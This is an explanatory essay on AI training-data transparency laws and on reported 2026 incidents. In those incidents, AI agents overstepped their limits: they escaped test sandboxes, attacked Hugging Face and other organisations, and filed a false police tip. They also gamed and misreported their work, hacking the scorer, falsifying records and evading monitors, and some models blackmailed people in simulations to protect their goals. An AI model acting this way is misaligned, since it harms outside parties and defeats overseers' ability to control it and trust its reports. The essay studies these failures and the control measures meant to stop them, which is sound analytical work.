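Even complete disclosure of training data would not be enough to show whether a model is biased. A developer can get a fair model from unrepresentative data by giving more weight to underrepresented groups during training, or get a biased model from good data. The audits of face-analysis software and the US hospital score found bias by examining outputs, without a disclosed list of the training data. LawAI, which studies AI law, notes that AB 2013 does not require developers to report on bias.

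The law became vaguer as it passed through the legislature. Industry groups objected that it would expose trade secrets and that its terms were unclear. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the data with a high-level summary, allowed ranges instead of exact sizes, and added exemptions.

Another Californian bill, AB 412, would close part of this gap by making developers identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist. Copyright arises as soon as somebody writes or draws something, and no register links every web page to its owner. But a developer could offer a search tool without knowing who owns each work, because authors would supply their own text. Such a tool would miss paraphrases and translations and might reveal something about how the company processes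 data, but it would still tell authors far more than a summary does.

### Duties that nobody checks

Shen and colleagues think food nutrition labels, to which advocates often compare disclosure, are a less favorable comparison than they seem. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions against misleading labels. US federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over a false label. The Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice, while a federal regulator was pursuing POM over its own health claims.

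Nobody can measure the share of copyrighted text in a model the way a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a box of cereal, and state agencies employ few people who could try. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it or require anyone to verify the summaries. California's attorney general can probably act under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but a private plaintiff would have to show that she lost money because of the missing disclosure. An illustrator who proved that a company used her drawings could still fail, because the use cost her money and the missing disclosure did not.

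The law also gives developers a reason to disclose little. A frank summary could help copyright owners sue for very large sums, while failing to publish one risks a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The EU's rules are stronger because they carry larger fines and have a regulator responsible for enforcing them. They also require a standard form, which makes summaries easier to compare, while California lets each company choose its own format.

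OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have posted summaries of their training data. OpenAI lists broad sources such as public data, partners, users and synthetic (computer-generated) data. Google uses one brief statement for all its generative AI services and says that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic tries to address every topic, and its summary is the most detailed of the three. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the summaries is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

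xAI posted a summary too, but it also sued California in December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and to give up trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case proceeds. He complained of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The appeals court heard arguments on November 18. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, which is a fair question about a law whose 12 topics are not a complete list. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the duty to publish remains in force.

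xAI may have a point about its rivals, who can learn from a list of sources which data to collect. But the more a summary leaves out to protect the company, the less it can tell anyone else, and California's lawyers have defended the law partly by stressing how general the summaries can be.

The case could affect much more than training data. US courts usually allow governments to require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, and xAI wants that rule to apply only to advertising or speech that proposes a sale. LawAI warns that this reasoning would also cast doubt on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts worry that a ruling might undo such laws even if xAI loses.

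California has prepared to enforce AB 2013, but there is little public sign of enforcement. Its Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance, and The American Bazaar reports that the attorney general is building an AI accountability program. In March, xAI complained that the state still had not said whether it planned to take action (Weld, 2026, *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*).

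Besides hiring more staff, an agency could use an AI agent to spot missing disclosures cheaply. Wan and colleagues had an agent search the public documents of the six companies that did not submit reports. On average, it found useful information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and it missed information that they had found on eight. Experts still had to discard its irrelevant findings, and it could not verify whether a company's statements were true.

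### Disclosures that change nothing

Even accurate disclosures may not change how companies behave. Shen and colleagues cite US home loans, for which borrowers receive about 50 different forms. The forms overwhelm the people they are meant to protect, and predatory lending has continued. A full account of a model's training data would be even harder to read, so journalists, researchers and nonprofits would have to interpret it.

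To act on a disclosure, readers also need an alternative model. If every good writing model has learned from copyrighted text, a customer who objects to that has no good model to switch to.

Companies may also comply with the law in a way that makes things worse. After US law required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, sesame appeared in more foods, leaving people with the allergy fewer things to eat. Manufacturers that listed sesame ran little risk, while those that left it out had to guard against stray seeds. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material also carries little legal risk, since it can hardly be false and would be true of almost any developer.

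### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters of these laws can accept most of this and still argue that outsiders must know what a company did before they can audit, sue or limit it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that developers control what the public knows about their systems and that transparency laws can break that monopoly. Shen and colleagues themselves call disclosure a necessary first step for protecting personal information.

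After the Transparency Index published its first scores in 2023, every company in the next edition disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, and some set up internal procedures for answering the researchers' questions. But the researchers had also begun asking companies for reports directly, so the scores don't fully explain the new disclosures. Many companies stopped cooperating the following year. The index also doesn't show that companies trained or tested their models differently.

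A lawsuit against Anthropic had a larger effect, with disclosure leading to liability and then to a change in conduct. Authors sued the company over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the case revealed what it had copied. In 2025 a judge ruled that training on the books was lawful but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

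That disclosure was very different from the kind AB 2013 requires. The authors could ask a court to order the company to hand over evidence about particular books, and copyright law made the answer expensive for the company. A court can also challenge an incomplete answer, while AB 2013 gives nobody that job. In another copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge called that "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

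Lawsuits mostly work after somebody has been harmed. A model that might escape its developer's control hasn't harmed anyone yet, so a regulator would need the right to demand risk assessments in advance and to question them. SB 53 partly meets this need by requiring developers to publish summaries and report incidents, but it doesn't let the state block a release because the risk looks too high.

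A pause with a threshold based on computing power would also require disclosure, because someone would have to know how much each developer was using. In the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used for their final training runs, and a pause would mainly be aimed at other companies. Developers could give these figures to a regulator in confidence, which would avoid most of xAI's objection about rivals.

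## The 2026 incidents with autonomous agents

When a welfare model or a face-matching program caused harm, officials could switch it off while they looked for the fault. Supporters of a pause worry about systems that do damage before anyone notices, or that their developers can't stop. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests, although nobody had told the agents to attack those organizations. The damage was small compared with the dangers described in the 2023 letter. But these were real cases of misalignment, so they give some evidence of how well engineering fixes and transparency measures work against it.

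### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had left off some of the safeguards it puts on its products to find out what the models could do without them. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for most of what followed.

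The agents found unknown flaws in an internal service they all used, and through it they exchanged messages and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Three outside researchers later examined the records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

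| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the internal service; OpenAI's security team starts repairs |
| July 8 | With the service rebuilt and testing resumed, agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
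| July 11 | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate; agents gain control of one of its own research clusters |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and discloses this |

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools, and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its models were responsible. The attack mostly died down on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why so many ended at once, but OpenAI did not begin shutting down the tests until a week later.

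The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data into a public dataset. The Decoder reports that credentials on four other platforms were compromised too. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI said its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

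### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found each answer, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never installed a check on how answers were found, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had without the attack.

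Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It is an old and usually harmless problem. In this case, OpenAI found that complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that the training had rewarded it. Forbidden communication between agents had also increased during a training run that contributed to the model.

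These models write out their reasoning as they work, in a "chain of thought". Some agents noted there that attacking a real company was outside their task, but attacked it anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. So the model had learned something about what it should not do, but not reliably enough to restrain hundreds of copies that were encouraging each other.

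### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI announced four main kinds of repair in August:

- **Isolation:** stronger barriers between the agents and the internet, which OpenAI's own models will keep testing with simulated attacks.
- **Monitoring:** automatic reading of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing.
- **Training:** rewards for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible, for distrusting unauthorized instructions from other agents, and for staying within the original task.
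- **Response:** clearer rules about who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The evidence that these repairs work comes mostly from tests OpenAI ran after the incident. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. Giving the model the instructions and software it runs with in ChatGPT could cut that rate more than a hundredfold.

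That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough when agents can share what they find. Reducing 700 attackers a hundredfold would leave seven, and a single agent set up the main message board, while a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials that started the break-in. OpenAI had also used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this type of behavior, so success on the same records is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of attack.

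The promised training is harder to judge because OpenAI has not given before-and-after figures for it. Wijk and colleagues did not assess any of the repairs, which were outside the scope of their investigation.

Better monitoring would not have helped unless somebody had acted on what it found. OpenAI's staff saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know what the messages meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. The 30-minute rule is meant to prevent this, but its success will depend on how many false alarms the monitors produce, since staff who keep pausing expensive work for nothing will be tempted to dismiss the next alert.

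OpenAI slowed its own frontier development to give its engineers time to make repairs. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had broken into three organizations. Two of them had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Anthropic found a fourth case in August while gathering records for METR. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

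An outside company had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
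| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

In July Anthropic said these cases were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation on September 9, after restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the record, were much more likely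 to judge that the systems were real.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was willing to cause harm to finish a task. The company could not find a single cause in the training. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because it had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation.

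In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is real progress, but at a 30% rate, a model that faced five such situations would have about an 83% chance of acting harmfully at least once, if the situations were independent. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is uncertain how they would act in a real one.

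The company's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior. But another type, which reads the chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. OpenAI's repairs also depend heavily on reading the chain of thought, so mistaken or misleading reasoning could make them less effective.

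### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

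Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, and the model filled in the site's form as though it might have information about a killing. The website's system marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

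Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days later. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they were angry the company had not told them for months. Some of the delay may have been the time Anthropic took to find the tip, which would also be worrying. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead that only Anthropic could have corrected.

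Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. The delay is a separate problem. A legal deadline might shorten it, though the 15-day limit in California's SB 53 would probably not cover a false tip. A deadline also has no effect until the company knows what its model has done.

### Were these ordinary security failures?

Some security specialists think the incidents have more to do with careless testing than with dangerous AI. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, which discusses both companies' disclosures, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos described the Hugging Face attack as mainly a failure of containment. He argued that the security practices of the past three decades still decide the outcome.

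Anthropic believes that none of its four break-ins would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense. OpenAI had monitors that might have caught its agents early, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It also missed warning signs in May and gave persistent agents tasks that may have had no solution. Engineers know how to correct all of these mistakes, and doing so does not require anyone to stop training better models.

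Although a security failure explains how the agents got out, it doesn't explain why they then attacked anyone. A payroll program accidentally connected to the internet would not have searched for another company's passwords. OpenAI had also tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. As models get better at finding such flaws, a sandbox that was adequate last year may no longer be.

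A case from Britain fits McKerchar's view less well, because the government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Liu and Gold of CNN report that the model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. Most useful agents need to work on the internet, so developers can't protect the public by keeping them offline. Developers can rely on the safeguards built into their products, which were missing or reduced in all these tests. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, but the incidents don't show how often it would occur with every safeguard on.

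### What outside scrutiny achieved

Each disclosure led to others. Hugging Face published its account on July 16, OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21, and Anthropic then searched its own records and found break-ins that two of the victims had missed. Preparing for METR's review turned up another. Without the first disclosures, Anthropic might not have known about its own cases, and the public might never have heard of them. The disclosures have so far achieved more than most of the transparency laws.

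METR's investigators also reported findings that OpenAI's public summary left out. They said agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions because the agents thought the scorer would read those records. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications. This matters for the repairs because a monitor that relies on a false record may miss what an agent did.

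But OpenAI decided how much the investigators could see. They spent six days at the company over three visits. The dates OpenAI chose for them to cover excluded most of the earlier warning signs and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

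Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to those conclusions without disclosure in the report. They also found the company forthcoming, since it invited them back and supplied more records after they pointed out gaps. Still, a regulator with a legal right to the records would not depend on the company's invitation.

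OpenAI also decided when to release the details. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were demanding more information, while OpenAI promised a report without giving a date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. The full report came out on August 26, five weeks after OpenAI admitted its role. That is quick for a complicated investigation, but other developers were running similar tests in the meantime.

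Since then, both companies have promised to disclose more. On September 16, OpenAI published six more cases of misbehavior, including attempts to hide mistakes and invent data, and a new framework for reporting such cases. It also said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had also concluded that the industry should slow down.

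This openness came after the harm, so it could not have protected Hugging Face, though it helped other developers look for the same fault. An outside evaluator permanently based at OpenAI might have understood what the messages in May meant. But OpenAI's own employees had seen the messages, and their discovery didn't reach the people who needed it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had disclosed or to whom.

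Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it. They also said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

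Outsiders can't tell who is right. Records of these incidents may contain trade secrets or unrepaired security flaws, so a company could have good reason to punish careless sharing. But an evaluator depends on employees who are willing to answer questions, and the researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals were already discouraging open disagreement. The statements could have that effect even if they are accurate.

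Clearer terms, such as those in Anthropic's agreement with METR, would help. The agreement gives the investigators access to Anthropic's employees and permits those employees to share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks, compared with METR's six days at OpenAI. Employees covered by such an agreement would have less reason to fear talking to an evaluator, although this permission also comes from the company, not the law.

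### Faults that researchers can measure

The best argument for engineering fixes comes from misalignment experiments in which researchers could measure the fault. Anthropic suspected that faulty training tasks, which a model can pass only or most easily by cheating, were teaching its models to be reckless. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

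A developer can therefore reduce the risk by repairing the tasks. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some faulty tasks remained in use because human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automatic warnings about them.

AI can do some of the repair work itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this also works on large models, AI could speed up repair along with the other work it accelerates.

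All ten failures came with a way to measure them. This matters a great deal because an agent can change the training, run the test, keep the change if the failure becomes rarer, and try again. It can do this hundreds of times without understanding why a change works. It can't do this for a failure nobody has thought of, because there is no test to run.

Ordinary testing has a similar limit. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 tests, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time under similar conditions. If the company then runs 30,000 agents, it could still see up to about 30 failures. More tests would reduce that uncertainty, but only for the conditions they cover. OpenAI would not have learned how its agents would behave with a message board by running three million tests without one.

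Anthropic's experience with simulated blackmail fits this pattern. In earlier simulations, models blackmailed people to protect their own goals. The company has since made substantial progress on those tests, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, but new scenarios have revealed other failures, such as altering records and hiding changes to code, which researchers can now measure as well. Finding and fixing failures this way is reasonable as long as each new one first appears in a simulation or does little damage.

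Trying to fix misalignment can also make it harder to detect. If developers penalize a model whenever its chain of thought reveals cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it there. Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought for this reason, but found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs. Correcting the hospital score did not carry this risk, because the score could not learn to hide its bias from the next audit.

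When no test gives a reliable answer, someone has to use judgment, which is slow. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and a person had to decide what to do about each task that the automatic checks flagged. More capable models might take over these decisions, but greater capability alone may not make them good at it. Until they are, the speed of human review will limit this part of the repair.

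Some failures appear only when agents work together. OpenAI lists four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the attack, one of which was agents adopting goals from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that agents used the message board to share ways to cheat, and that some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

A developer who tests agents one at a time can't observe such behavior. Testing them in groups would help, but nobody can try every channel agents might use to communicate. OpenAI's agents found one in a service meant for installing software.

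## Proposals to slow frontier development, and what they would add

After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic traced faults, changed their training and safeguards, and published accounts of what went wrong, much as critics of the 2023 pause letter would have wanted. But both companies also concluded that safety work would fall behind unless the industry slowed down. Most of the proposals that followed would slow training without stopping it, and they depend on outsiders being able to see what happens inside the companies.

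### A letter from laboratory staff

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

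The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown in case the world needs one, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

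*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that staff at these companies wanted the government's help because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose, with invented scores, that two laboratories get 3 points each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each laboratory scores higher by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both race and get 1 point instead of 3.

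A penalty of 2 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. If the rival slowed down, racing would earn 2 points and slowing down would earn 3. If the rival raced, racing would earn −1 and slowing down would earn 0. But nobody can impose the penalty without knowing who is racing.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan published in September, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023 because laboratories could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he argues, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

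Two developments persuaded him that the industry should now slow down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI. He says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The other was the Hugging Face attack. It did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

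He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spend it on alignment. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
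3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step straight away.

### Evaluators who can check the pace

Critics of the 2023 letter mostly treated transparency as an alternative to a pause. In Amodei's plan, transparency makes a slowdown possible, because embedded evaluators would verify that companies keep their promises about the pace of development.

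Anthropic has since promised, for example, not to use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after its training ends. To check this, an outsider would have to know when training ended, what work the model did over the next two weeks and what that work was for. A published safety summary would probably not include this much detail. The promise also lets the model do safety research during that time, so the company could be tempted to label a borderline project as safety research. An evaluator who could read the computing records and question the engineers would have a reasonable chance of noticing this.

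The same evaluators could look for faults. Amodei wants them to assess both a company's finished models and how it trains them, and to report incidents.

His precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside the banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, though, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in. Even those powers may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

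Evaluators also can't inspect a company that refuses to admit them, or a laboratory in another country. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the staff letter, wants companies to disclose more about their training runs and their internal use of models. But he adds that transparency alone won't solve an international race, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes.

### Five principles and a two-week wait

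On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned his plan into principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what they would require:

1. **Risk assessment:** a company assesses the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
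2. **Testing:** government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model, and the government can block a release, internal use or a training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company must admit them.
4. **A speed limit:** a significantly more capable model can't help to improve later models until a waiting period has passed.
5. **Pacing:** the law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

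For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered a cap on the computing power companies use for capability research. According to Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds. A company whose model reached a threshold could not keep training or deploying it without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei likes this approach because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train.

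Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow some of this. Besides the 14-day wait, it has delayed its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text) from November until at least January. Parekh reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

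The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants a much longer slowdown, has estimated how much delay such measures would cause (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei suggests an initial legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that if this began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Because other research continues during the six-week pretraining delay, the group's model puts its effect at only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate.

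These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and nobody can test them yet. But if they are roughly right, the waiting period would provide only a small part of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The capability thresholds would have to provide the rest, and he has not said where to set them.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They say that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They want all the laboratories to accept shared limits, which would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit.

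To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it always gives the correct token a probability of 50%, its perplexity is 2, and if it always gives 25%, its perplexity is 4. Lower is therefore better. Researchers usually quote the logarithm:

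log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the model gave to a token that actually came next.

Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 120 for both. If one model splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their scores are 1.0 and 0.75, and the second model appears much closer to a fixed limit. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would count against Anthropic. Dividing the sum by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this.

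A harder problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore train a more dangerous agent without coming any closer to the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, may have this in mind when he says the limits should also draw on other measurements. He also wants to link each limit to a concrete research result. For example, before going further, companies might have to develop a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

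Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. However, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost".

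### Which commitments bind anyone

The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei called it only "a start". The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. That report is a reason to doubt that companies can police themselves.

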